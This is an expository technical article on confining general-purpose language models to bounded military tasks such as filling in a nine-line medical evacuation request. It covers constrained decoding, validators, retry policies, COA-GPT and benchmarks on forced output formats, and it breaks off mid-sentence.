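# Engineering methods for narrowing general-purpose language models to bounded military tasks

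## What a bounded military task is and why a general-purpose model does not fit it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large and broad body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. The result is a general-purpose model, which will attempt almost any request, whether to translate a letter, summarise a manual, write software or explain a point of law. Armed forces often want such models for much narrower work, such as filling in standard messages, answering questions from doctrine or sorting incoming reports.

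General-purpose models are attractive partly because they already do some military tasks fairly well. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant about military uses and then tried it on a few. It summarised a handbook and a mission report well with no extra military training, and they concluded that summarising and drafting text are the most readily achievable uses. US policy also encourages the use of these models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs security agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models broadly available" to their staff, but also to choose technologies "optimized for their intended use". These instructions are in tension because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, are not built for any single use.

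A task is bounded if someone can describe its permitted inputs, outputs and sources in advance. The description need not list every case, as long as a person can use it to decide whether a given input or output is permitted. Narrowing is any method that confines a general-purpose model to a bounded task.

### The nine-line evacuation request

The US Army's manual *Medical Evacuation* (ATP 4-02.2) specifies the contents, order and code letters of the radio request a soldier makes for a helicopter or ambulance to evacuate casualties. Lines 1 to 5 of the nine-line request go first because the evacuation unit needs them to set out. The other four can follow while the aircraft is on its way.

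| Line | Content | Permitted values (wartime) | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location of the pickup site | Grid coordinates with grid zone letters | Format; whether the grid lies in the unit's area; match with the message |
| 2 | Radio frequency, call sign and suffix | Entries in the unit's signal instructions | Nearly everything, against those instructions |
| 3 | Number of patients by precedence | A to E, with a number for each | Code letter; patient total against line 5 |
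| 4 | Special equipment | A none, B hoist, C extraction equipment, D ventilator | Code letter |
| 5 | Number of patients by type | L (litter) or A (ambulatory), with a number | Code letter; patient total against line 3 |
| 6 | Security of the pickup site | N no enemy, P possible enemy, E enemy in area, X enemy in area and armed escort required | Code letter |
| 7 | Method of marking the site | A panels, B pyrotechnics, C smoke, D none, E other | Code letter |
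| 8 | Patient nationality and status | A US military, B US civilian, C non-US military, D non-US civilian, E enemy prisoner of war | Code letter |
| 9 | Contamination | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear; blank if none | Code letter |

In peacetime line 6 holds the number and type of injuries, and line 9 a description of the terrain. The precedence codes in line 3 carry the most weight:

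- A, urgent: evacuation within one hour at most, to save life, limb or eyesight.
- B, urgent-surgical: the same urgency, for a patient who also needs surgery close to the front before travelling further.
- C, priority: evacuation within four hours, before the patient's condition becomes urgent.
- D, routine: evacuation within 24 hours.
- E, convenience: a medical vehicle would be convenient, but the patient does not strictly need one.

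A person under stress might send a message like this invented one: "Two hurt at the bridge, grid November Kilo 4150 7720. One's bleeding badly from the leg, tourniquet on, can't walk. Other one cut his hand, he's up and about. We're Dagger Six on 40.50. Haven't seen anybody since this morning. We'll throw smoke." The bounded task is to turn this message into the nine lines.

Some lines can be filled in directly from the message. It gives the grid and the frequency, one patient needs a litter and one can walk, and smoke is code C. Line 6 is harder, since "haven't seen anybody since this morning" could mean N or P. Line 3 requires a judgment on whether the leg wound is A or B, which affects where the aircraft should take the patient. The sender never mentions nationality, which line 8 requires, so a model that enters "A" because most such requests concern American soldiers is guessing.

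A program holding the day's signal instructions can check line 2 almost completely. It can confirm that the grid in line 1 has the right form and matches the digits in the message, but not that the casualties are there. It can reject a request in which lines 3 and 5 give different numbers of patients, but otherwise it can confirm little more about lines 3 to 9 than that each letter is permitted. Only someone at the scene can tell how bad the wound is or whether enemy soldiers are nearby, so under the manual the medic or senior person present normally supplies the precedence, and the unit leader supplies the information on site security. A request with "N" in line 6 when enemy soldiers are nearby is a valid but wrong output, because it satisfies the schema (the formal description of the fields, types and permitted values) but contains false information.

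### How a model produces text, and why that hinders testing

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters such as common words, pieces of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. The model consists of billions of numbers called weights. In training, a program runs the model on a passage to predict each next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference means using the trained model with its weights fixed.

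At inference the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The operator sets the temperature $T$. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token and a high value spreads it out. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Suppose the text has reached line 3 of the evacuation request and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.3 (made-up figures). About three in ten runs on the same message will then produce "B", the code for a patient who needs surgery.

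Setting the temperature to zero makes the program take the top-scoring token every time. This removes most of the variation between runs on the same input, although rounding differences on parallel hardware can let a little back in. The output can still change with the wording of the input. If one sender says "gushing" and another says "bleeding badly", the scores will differ, and the top token may differ too.

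When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day, it listed further kinds of document suitable for summarising, for no apparent reason. They called this inconsistency a major concern that any military application would have to address with extensive testing. They did not measure the variation, and random sampling may not have caused it, because a consumer product can also change overnight for other reasons.

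The larger difficulty is the number of cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a message of 60 tokens can take $100{,}000^{60} = 10^{300}$ forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list, and the model will produce some output for the gibberish as well. Free-text answers are just as numerous. The nine-line format greatly reduces the number of possible outputs. For a single casualty in wartime, with one code per line and a blank line 9 counted as a value, lines 3 to 9 allow 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 20,000 combinations. The format does not reduce the number of possible inputs, because the sender can still phrase the message in any way.

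Ordinary software can also have too many possible inputs to list, but testers can read the code to choose which ones to test. If the program treats every eight-digit grid in the same way, a few tests can stand for all of them. A language model has no readable branches that show which inputs it treats alike, so a correct answer to one message is only statistical evidence about the next, and only if the next resembles the test messages. New units, new slang and bad radio links all make messages less like those in the test. An enemy who learns that a model handles the traffic can search for wording that causes errors, which a random sample of past messages would not contain. Small error rates also add up across a form. If a model gets each line of a nine-line form right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets the whole form right about 91 percent of the time.

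A general-purpose model can also do many things the task does not need. The radio operator may ask it how long a tourniquet can stay on, or what the unit should do next, and it will answer these out-of-scope requests whether or not anyone has tested its answers. Ordering the operator to use the model only for evacuation requests does not remove that ability. Weapons designers face an easier form of a related problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself but reportedly needs an operator's approval before it engages a target. The drone's designers can put the restriction at one known point, the decision to strike. A language model has no such point, because someone may act on any sentence it writes.

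### Predictable behavior and checkable output

A system is predictable if it behaves in use as it did in testing, within a stated error rate. Its output is checkable if a person or program can verify it before anyone uses it. A system can have either property without the other.

Suppose a model assigns precedence codes from the text of radio messages and gets 4 percent of them wrong, both in testing and month after month in the field. The model is predictable, so a planner can decide whether that error rate is tolerable. But a dispatcher looking at a single "C" can't tell whether it is wrong without calling the medic. A second model might copy grid references and miscopy 1 percent of them one week and 6 percent the next, after a new operator with a strong accent comes on shift. Its error rate is unpredictable, but its output is checkable, because a program can compare every grid with the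 transcript and stop each miscopied one. This check won't catch errors in the transcript itself.

Somebody has to deal with each request the check rejects, so an unpredictable model causes unpredictable delays even when the check is good. A check can also find only errors that conflict with what it compares the output against. Comparison with the schema catches a precedence code of "F", and comparison with the message catches a wrong digit, but neither catches a sender's misjudgment of the wound.

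### What official policy asks for

The best-known American text, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing that gives sufficient confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This is close to a demand for predictability under the hardest condition, an enemy who adapts. The directive gives no figure for how often a system must function as anticipated, and it leaves the department's research and engineering office to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It calls for rigorous testing of systems with AI, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out in June 2026 that it sets no specific testing protocols for the technology.

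The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover a program that fills in evacuation requests. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, are broader. The "Reliable" principle requires the department's AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested and assured "within those defined uses" throughout its life. Limiting a system to a bounded task is one way to meet this requirement, which a chatbot open to any question has trouble meeting.

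This wording dates from January 2023. The June 2026 memorandum gave the Secretary of War (the administration has rebranded the Department of Defense as the Department of War) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The 2023 text is therefore the one to quote, though a newer version may differ.

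The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robustness extends this to conditions outside the intended ones. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is close to checkability but is a lower bar, since the corrective action may come after the output has had its effect. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters for predictability as well as for supply, because test results for one version may not hold for a modified one.

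Other rules rely on checking the model's output. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction classes AI-generated code as unverified input and requires human approval for changes to security- or safety-critical functions, so it does not depend on the model behaving consistently. This works for code because a reviewer can read and run it before anyone relies on it.

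International demand for predictability has weakened. In September 2026 the American and Russian delegations had two requirements removed from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, that systems operate "predictably" and that they operate "reliably", according to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. Monitoring inside the Pentagon is also uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small, ten out of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody can know whether a system behaves in use as it did in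 testing.

### Where the six methods act, and what counts as a loss

Three of the methods for narrowing a model change its weights or train a new model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the wanted task or subject, such as thousands of radio messages paired with correct nine-line requests. The second method uses the same process to teach the model to decline out-of-scope requests, such as the question about the tourniquet. Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher, so that the student can do the task on a laptop or a vehicle computer.

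The remaining three methods can be used without changing the model's weights. Vetted retrieval acts on the input by supplying the model with passages from an approved document collection and requiring it to base its answers on them. Constrained decoding acts during generation, blocking every token that would break a given schema. This guarantees the form of the output but not its truth. Checks and filters act mainly on the output. They use either a validator, a program of fixed rules that accepts or rejects the output, or a guard classifier, a second trained model that scores text as acceptable or not and can also screen inputs.

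Each of these may cause some capability loss, a term that here covers four separate measurements. The first is accuracy on the task itself, such as the share of evacuation requests with all nine lines right. A narrowing method can lower accuracy even while making the output tidier. The second is general ability, or how well the model still does on work outside the task. This matters even for a form-filling program, because making sense of a garbled message draws on broad knowledge of language and the world. The third is wrongful refusal, which means declining a request that lies inside the task, for example because a message describing a gunshot wound resembles the violent content that the model was trained to avoid. The fourth is delay, the time that the extra steps add between the message and the finished request, including the time a person spends on requests that a check has rejected.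 An urgent patient has at most an hour, and any delay uses up part of it.

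## What grammars and rule-based checks guarantee by construction

Constrained decoding and validators apply fixed rules to a model's output, so what they guarantee doesn't depend on testing the model. If the rules allow only the letters A to E as a request's precedence code, no message can produce an F there, however garbled or hostile it is. This is valuable for a system with more possible inputs than anyone can list. But the guarantee covers only what the rules cover, and enforcing them can increase the rate of errors that satisfy them.

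### From schema to masked token

Constrained decoding starts with the schema. A program converts it into a grammar, a set of rewriting rules that generate every legal output and nothing else. For line 3 of the evacuation request, a grammar in a simplified notation might read:

```
line3   =  entry   or   entry "," line3
entry   =  number code
number  =  digit   or   digit number
digit   =  "0" to "9"
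code    =  "A" or "B" or "C" or "D" or "E"
```

These rules generate "1A,1D", meaning one urgent patient and one routine patient. They do not generate "1 urgent" or "1F".

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an incremental parser that reads the model's unfinished output and returns the tokens that may come next. A token is allowed if the text can still be completed into a legal output after the token is added. For example, after "1", the grammar permits another digit or a letter from A to E. After "1A", it permits a comma or the end of the line.

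The model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols. A single token may contain "1A", which is two symbols, or only half of a call sign. The software therefore uses a parser to track completed symbols and a lexer to track the characters of the symbol still in progress. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a small formal language. When the text so far ends in "bv", only three operator names remain possible (bvand, bvlshr and bvor), so the next token must continue one of them. Handling the mismatch between tokens and symbols poorly can significantly reduce accuracy, according to *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024).

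The last two steps are arithmetic. Suppose the text has reached the "1" in line 3, and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.50, "B" 0.20 and the word "urgent" 0.30 (illustrative figures, with nothing left over for other tokens). Masking sets the probability of "urgent" to zero. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.70, so the program divides each by 0.70 to make them add up to 1 again, which is called renormalizing:

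$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{Z} \text{ if token } i \text{ is permitted, otherwise } 0, \qquad Z = \sum_{j \text{ permitted}} p_j$$

"A" rises to 0.714 and "B" to 0.286, and the program draws the next token from these new probabilities.

None of these steps accounts for meaning. If the model would have continued "urgent" into "urgent-surgical", that 0.30 should have gone to "B". Renormalizing instead divides it between "A" and "B" in proportion to their existing probabilities, so most of it goes to "A".

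The guarantee also requires software that works correctly and can read the model's probabilities at every step. An armed force that runs its own model has those probabilities, but one that calls a remote service depends on what the vendor offers. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), by the developers of one tool of this kind, reports that other tools "often crash or produce incorrect outputs". Even when the software works, masking ensures only that the output can still be completed, and the model may reach a length limit first. A form cut off in line 6 breaks the schema even though every token in it was legal.

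### Fields with no value for "not stated"

The message about the two casualties at the bridge doesn't give their nationality, and none of the five codes for line 8 means "unknown". Suppose the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.97, "A" (US military) 0.020, "C" (non-US military) 0.006 and the other three codes a combined 0.004. The mask removes everything except the five codes, so one of them is certain to appear. Their probabilities total only 0.03, but renormalizing raises "A" to 0.67 and "C" to 0.20. The finished form looks the same as it would if the sender had stated the nationality.

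One way to limit the damage is to have the program record $Z$, the share of probability that survived the mask. $Z$ is 0.03 here and 0.70 in the precedence example, and a very low value is a reason to send the form to a person. Another way is to add a "not stated" value to the schema, even though the manual has none, and have the program ask the sender whenever the model uses it. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, scores omissions, which lose information that was in the source, separately from hallucinations, which pass false information to later steps. In an evacuation request, a visible gap in line 8 can be filled with a radio call, but an invented "A" may go unnoticed until the aircraft lands.

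Designers can also instruct a model to invent values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting structured data from images, requires the model to enter the first value on the permitted list when it cannot find the value of a required field and the schema supplies no default. This does no harm in a benchmark whose scorers know the rule. A model following the same rule on the evacuation request would enter "US military" for a missing nationality and "no enemy" for missing information about site security.

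Allowing a model to answer "not stated" does not make it likely to do so. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models a social media post with its like and reply counts but not the text of the replies, and asked what people thought of it. GPT-5.5 invented an answer in 2 percent of trials when it could write freely, and in all 40 trials when it was prompted to fill in a form with a required sentiment field. It stopped inventing answers when the form offered "insufficient evidence" as an escape value, but the nine smaller open-weight models mostly did not. Usman also ran five of these smaller models under enforced masking, with 40 trials each, and they never used the escape value on any of the three fields that mattered.

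These results come from one independent researcher's small samples of synthetic items. The open models invented answers in 65 to 100 percent of trials even in free text, so the form was not the main cause of their errors. A second test, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, is closer to a military form. GPT-5.5 invented a value for the required sentiment code in all 20 trials, but when it had to supply a customer quotation, it wrote that none was available. Lines 3 to 9 of the evacuation request are almost entirely codes and counts, which leave no room for such a caveat.

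### Masking and the probability of the correct answer

Engineers often suspect that forcing a format makes a model less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that under certain conditions masking cannot do this. The proof is short. Without a mask, the probability that the model produces the correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a mask, the program divides each of those by the $Z$ for its step. If the correct answer is $Y^*$ and it has $T$ tokens, then

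$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 \times Z_2 \times \dots \times Z_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because each $Z$ is a sum of probabilities and cannot exceed 1. If the mask leaves 0.7 at one step, 0.9 at another and 1 at the rest, the correct answer becomes 1/(0.7 × 0.9) = 1.59 times as probable. The two sides are equal only if the mask never removes anything the model might have written along the way.

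The result depends on four assumptions:

- The prompt and the expected output format are the same with and without the mask. If the unmasked model may answer in a sentence and the masked one must fill in a form, the comparison is between two different tasks.
- Any reasoning the model writes before its answer is the same in both cases. The mask applies only to the answer.
- The schema permits the correct answer.
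- At every step, at least one permitted token has a probability above zero. Otherwise the program has nothing to draw.

The assumption that a schema leaves the model's reasoning unchanged fails when the schema contains a "reason" field, because the model then reasons within the schema's constraints and may reason differently. Nguyen and colleagues show that constraining reasoning can help or hurt, and that nobody can predict which without knowing which lines of reasoning are good.

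The schema can exclude the correct answer without anyone noticing. The two casualties at the bridge need different precedence codes, so a schema that allows only one code in line 3 makes the correct line impossible. Nguyen and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which some models wrap their forms in the markings that set off computer code on web pages. If the receiving software would have accepted a wrapped form but the schema does not allow the markings, masking removes outputs that would have counted as correct.

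In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of incomplete constraints, which block some valid code as well as errors. They used software that prevents type errors in TypeScript, a programming language, but also rejects some legal code, such as calls to functions defined later in the program. Models that could not write the programs they would otherwise have written produced improbable text and sometimes ran out of time. One model with 32 billion weights solved 82.3 percent of a standard problem set without the software and 72.3 percent with it. In a separate experiment on syntax, a complete constraint improved on unconstrained generation by amounts ranging from 2.5 percent for a large model to 54 percent for a small one, while incomplete versions cut the share of correct programs by up to 97 percent.

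The proof concerns answers drawn at random, but Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their experiments at temperature zero, where the program always takes the top-scoring token. A simpler argument covers that case. If the unmasked model produces the correct answer, each token of that answer had the highest score at its step. If the schema also permits the answer, those tokens still score highest after masking, so the masked model produces the same text. As long as the other assumptions hold, masking at temperature zero can therefore correct a wrong answer but can't make a correct one wrong.

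The proof does not limit how much more probable a wrong answer can become. Suppose the correct precedence in the earlier example is "B", because the leg wound needs surgery close to the front. Without the mask, the model enters "B" 20 percent of the time, a valid but wrong "A" 50 percent of the time, and "urgent", which any program would reject, 30 percent of the time. With the mask, it enters "B" 28.6 percent of the time and "A" 71.4 percent of the time. Accuracy rises, as the proof requires, but the outputs that would have alerted somebody are gone, and most of them have become valid but wrong answers.

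### How masking distorts the choice among valid outputs

A mask checks only whether a token can still lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose a model starts its output with $x$ 90 percent of the time and with $y$ 10 percent of the time. The rest of the output is valid 1 percent of the time after $x$ and 90 percent of the time after $y$.

| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Probability of a valid output | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
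|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| $y$ | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

If the model ran freely and a program discarded every invalid output, 9 percent of the remaining outputs would begin with $x$. With masking, 90 percent do, because both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask permits both and leaves the model's preference for $x$ unchanged. After $x$, the mask forces the output into endings to which the model gave a total probability of 1 percent.

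Throwing away invalid outputs divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, so the valid outputs keep their proportions. Masking instead divides each valid output's probability by the product of the $Z$ values along its path, so an output that passes through a step where $Z$ is very small becomes much more likely than under the original model.

In *AdapTrack*, for example, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix. The code used a version of a library in which the function "matrix_rank" no longer exists, and the correct function was "linalg.matrix_rank".

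| Function | Valid? | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank | Yes, and correct | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | Yes, but computes something else | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model started with "matrix", which the mask allowed because other valid functions begin that way. After "matrix_", it gave the forbidden "rank" a probability of 99.59 percent, but the mask blocked "rank", so the model had to choose among the remaining options. The result Nguyen and colleagues proved holds here too, since the correct function became slightly more probable, but the wrong one became almost 300 times more probable. If a program had simply discarded invalid outputs, the correct function would have made up at least 45 percent of the remaining outputs (19.21 out of at most 42.56).

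Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) had earlier defined the problem precisely in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked a model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only "00000" and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30 percent, because the model began with 0 about half the time and could then only write "00000". This does not contradict the proof either, because the expected format changed between the two measurements. The 90 percent includes strings of any length, most of which the grammar would not have allowed.

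The distortion affects some fields in a military form much more than others. When every value of a field is a single token, as with the precedence letters, the model makes one choice, and masking produces valid values in exactly the same proportions as discarding invalid outputs would. The risk is greater in fields whose values are several tokens long and share a beginning. Suppose call signs changed at midnight and today's list contains "Dagger Two" but no longer "Dagger Six". The sender, out of habit, says "We're Dagger Six". Once the model has copied "Dagger", the mask allows only "Two", which gives a different unit's call sign. A designer can reduce this risk by having the model choose from short codes with different first tokens.

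Researchers have proposed several corrections, none of which weakens the format guarantee. The method of Park and colleagues samples repeatedly and lowers its estimate for beginnings that led to invalid output. Özgü and colleagues found that it ran up to 20 times slower than plain masking. The method of Li and colleagues lets the program back up. In their example, once "rank" turns out to be forbidden, the program keeps "matrix" only about 1 time in 100 and otherwise chooses a new beginning. Özgü and colleagues trained a very small extra model to estimate, from the state of the parser and lexer, how likely each permitted token is to end in a valid output. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking and brought the output four to five times closer to the proportions that discarding invalid outputs would give.

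*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trained the model to prefer outputs that fit the grammar, which improved results by an average of 9.8 points over plain masking on three tasks. The training adds no running time, but it changes the weights, so earlier test results no longer apply.

The first three corrections bring the output closer to what the model would have written had it kept to the format. This helps when the model's assessment is right, but if the model assessed the wound incorrectly, the corrections reproduce that error more faithfully.

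### What validators check

A grammar handles spelling and order well but is poorly suited to comparing distant parts of a form or looking something up. A validator does those checks on the finished output. Its rules fall into four main types.

| Type of check | Example for the evacuation request | What the program needs | Error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Number of patients is between 1 and 50 | Only the rule | A plausible wrong number |
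| Existence | Call sign appears in today's signal instructions | A current list | A real call sign that belongs to another unit |
| Consistency | No ventilator in line 4 if every patient in line 5 can walk | The other fields | Two fields that are wrong in the same way |
| Authority | The radio that sent the message belongs to a unit allowed to request evacuation | The sender's identity, from the network | A mistaken sender, or a captured radio |

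Like a grammar, each rule gives a guarantee that holds whatever the model does. No request that breaks the rule goes any further. But the guarantee is only as good as the data behind the rule. A validator using yesterday's signal instructions will reject correct call signs and accept expired ones.

The check on authority must not rely on the model. If the model fills in a "sender" field from the text of the message, anyone who types "This is Dagger Six" gets Dagger Six's authority. The program has to take the sender's identity from the radio or the user account.

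Range and existence rules could go into the mask instead of the validator. Nguyen and colleagues call these rules validity constraints, and in their experiments the constraints brought the most consistent gains in accuracy, up to 17.4 points. In one case, a model asked to join the last letters of four names listed all four letters correctly but dropped one from its final answer. A rule requiring exactly four letters restored the missing letter.

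That worked because the right answer was permitted and already present in the model's own text. In the call sign example, the right answer is not on the list, so a mask turns "Dagger Six" into "Dagger Two" and nobody learns that the sender used an expired call sign. An existence check alone would accept "Dagger Two", since that unit is real. Only a comparison with the original message would catch the substitution. A rule is safer in the mask when a violation can only be a writing error by the model, and safer in the validator when a violation may mean that something is wrong with the message.

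A guard classifier can screen for bad outputs that fixed rules cannot describe, but only measurement can show how often it misses them.

### Reject, retry or ask a person

When a check fails, the system can reject the request, run the model again or pass the case to a person. Running the model again is cheap, and it often works. Suppose a model's outputs are correct 80 percent of the time, wrong in a way the validator detects 15 percent of the time, and wrong in a way it cannot detect 5 percent of the time. If the program retries until the validator accepts, only the 80 and the 5 can ever come out, so

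$$\frac{80}{85} = 94.1\% \text{ correct}, \qquad \frac{5}{85} = 5.9\% \text{ wrong and undetected}$$

The model needs 1/0.85 = 1.18 attempts per request on average. Out of 100 requests, retrying turns the 15 that the validator flags into 14.1 correct outputs and 0.9 undetected errors, which brings the model's total undetected errors to 5.9. If a person handled those 15 instead, the model's total would be 5.

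This calculation assumes that every message is equally hard and every attempt independent. In practice some messages are harder than others. Suppose the model always gets 75 of 100 messages right. On each of the other 25 it is correct 20 percent of the time, detectably wrong 60 percent and undetectably wrong 20 percent. The overall figures for a first attempt are the same as before: 80 correct, 15 detected and 5 undetected. But on the hard messages correct and undetectably wrong outputs are equally likely, so retrying until an output is accepted leaves half of those messages with an undetected error. The system now delivers 12.5 undetected errors per 100 requests, compared with 5.9 in the simple calculation. Testers cannot tell from the first-attempt figures alone which of the two situations applies. They would have to run each message several times and record whether failures cluster on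 particular messages.

Retries also need some variation, so a program running at temperature zero has to raise the temperature or change the prompt. Designers often add the validator's error message to the prompt, such as "lines 3 and 5 give different numbers of patients". The model can then pass the check by changing either line, but one of those changes may be wrong.

Masking and retrying can partly replace each other. Retrying until the output is valid preserves the relative probabilities the model gives to valid outputs, as Park and colleagues point out, but it can take very long when valid outputs are rare. In the example with $x$ and $y$, 9.9 percent of free outputs are valid, so the program would need about ten attempts per valid output. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) describes the same choice between heavy computation and distorted output,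 and proposes a method that falls between the two.

When the message lacks the needed information, the only useful response is to pass the case to a person. Retrying cannot recover the nationality of two casualties if the sender never gave it. Allowing only one or two retries before passing the case to a person limits both the delay and the growth in undetected errors. In the simple calculation, one retry leaves 92 percent correct, 5.75 percent wrong and undetected, and 2.25 percent for a person to handle. Rejecting an evacuation request without telling anyone is hard to defend, because the casualties still need help even if the form is invalid.

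### Model-written orders in a simulator: COA-GPT

An early military experiment used a fixed output format and very little rule-based checking. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory had versions of GPT-4 write courses of action, which are candidate plans for a mission. They tested the plans in the strategy game StarCraft II, modified to represent an armored task force that must cross a river and seize an objective. The prompt described the mission and terrain, quoted some doctrine and listed every unit with its identification number and position.

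The model returned each plan as a structured text file with one command for each friendly unit. Each command was either to move to a point and fight anything met on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. A person looked at the plan as a map with arrows and a short summary, asked for changes in plain language and approved it. Software then translated the commands into function calls in the game and ran the battle several times.

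The prompt set the limits on the plans, telling the model to give every friendly unit a command and hostile units none. Goecks and Waytowich describe no grammar or validator that enforced these rules between the model and the game. The sample plan in the prompt shows why one would have been useful. Its order for an aviation unit contains the identification number of a mechanized infantry unit and omits the target coordinates that the command requires. The other sample order uses a command called "move_unit", which is not one of the two listed commands.

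These mistakes are in the example the model was supposed to imitate, not in its plans. Goecks and Waytowich do not report how many of the generated orders had similar mistakes. A grammar would have blocked the unlisted command and the missing coordinates. A consistency check would have caught the wrong unit, because each order states the unit's number twice. Two checks against the unit list in the prompt could have confirmed that every friendly unit had exactly one order and that every target was hostile.

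The experiment relied instead on human approval and on simulation. The human feedback was scripted. Every plan received the same two comments, the first asking for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation, so the results do not show whether a reviewer looking at arrows on a map would notice a faulty order. In simulation, with 50 runs for each version of the system, the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average. It also tended to lose more friendly units than the other methods, which Goecks and Waytowich think may be because each unit got a single order at the start and kept to it. The simulated enemy held fixed positions, apart from one aircraft on a fixed patrol, so a good score does not show that a plan would work against an enemy that moves its forces.

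## Experiments on forcing answers into a fixed format

Nguyen and colleagues' proof that masking does no harm holds only if the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same. Engineers often change all three when they add a schema to a working system. Experiments since 2024 have produced conflicting results on whether this makes the model less accurate, partly because researchers differ in how they score correct answers that no program could read.

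### The first reports of a loss

The dispute began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. In one condition the models answered in ordinary prose. In the strictest, software forced their output into JSON, a text format that stores data as field names and values. Forced JSON usually gave the worst results on the reasoning tasks. On classification it did about as well as prose and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was markedly better with forced JSON at picking a patient's illness from 49 candidates.

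Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a reasoning task that asked for the last letters of several words, joined together, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every forced JSON reply. A model generates text in order, so the reasoning came too late to improve the answer. A schema for the evacuation request would have the same flaw if it asked for the precedence code before a description of the wound. Tam and colleagues also tested a newer OpenAI interface that enforces a complete schema. With it, GPT-4o mini scored 86.1 percent on the last-letter task, against 83.1 percent in prose, but it still scored about three points lower than in prose on school maths problems.

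### Valid but wrong answers from small models

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) studied models small enough to run on a laptop or phone. Three models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 1.7 billion weights, each answered the same 1,000 computer-generated problems in five output modes, for 15,000 outputs in total. The problems covered short sums, last letters, keeping track of who holds a key after several swaps, true-or-false logic, and choosing the details of a calendar entry. The paper mainly compares asking for JSON in the prompt with using a mask to enforce a minimal JSON schema.

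| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Contains the correct answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and usable by a program | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Ray stresses the fall in accuracy from 19.7 to 11.0 percent, but the first figure includes correct answers inside broken JSON, which a receiving program would have rejected. Counting only correct answers in valid JSON, the share of correct outputs fell from 12.0 to 11.0 percent, which is within the margin of error. The mask had a larger effect on the errors. Without it, 38.5 percent of outputs failed the format check and could have gone to a person. With it, almost none failed, and nearly all the outputs that would have failed were valid but wrong. Among outputs that passed the check, the share that were correct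 fell from 19.5 percent (12.0 out of 61.5) to 11 percent.

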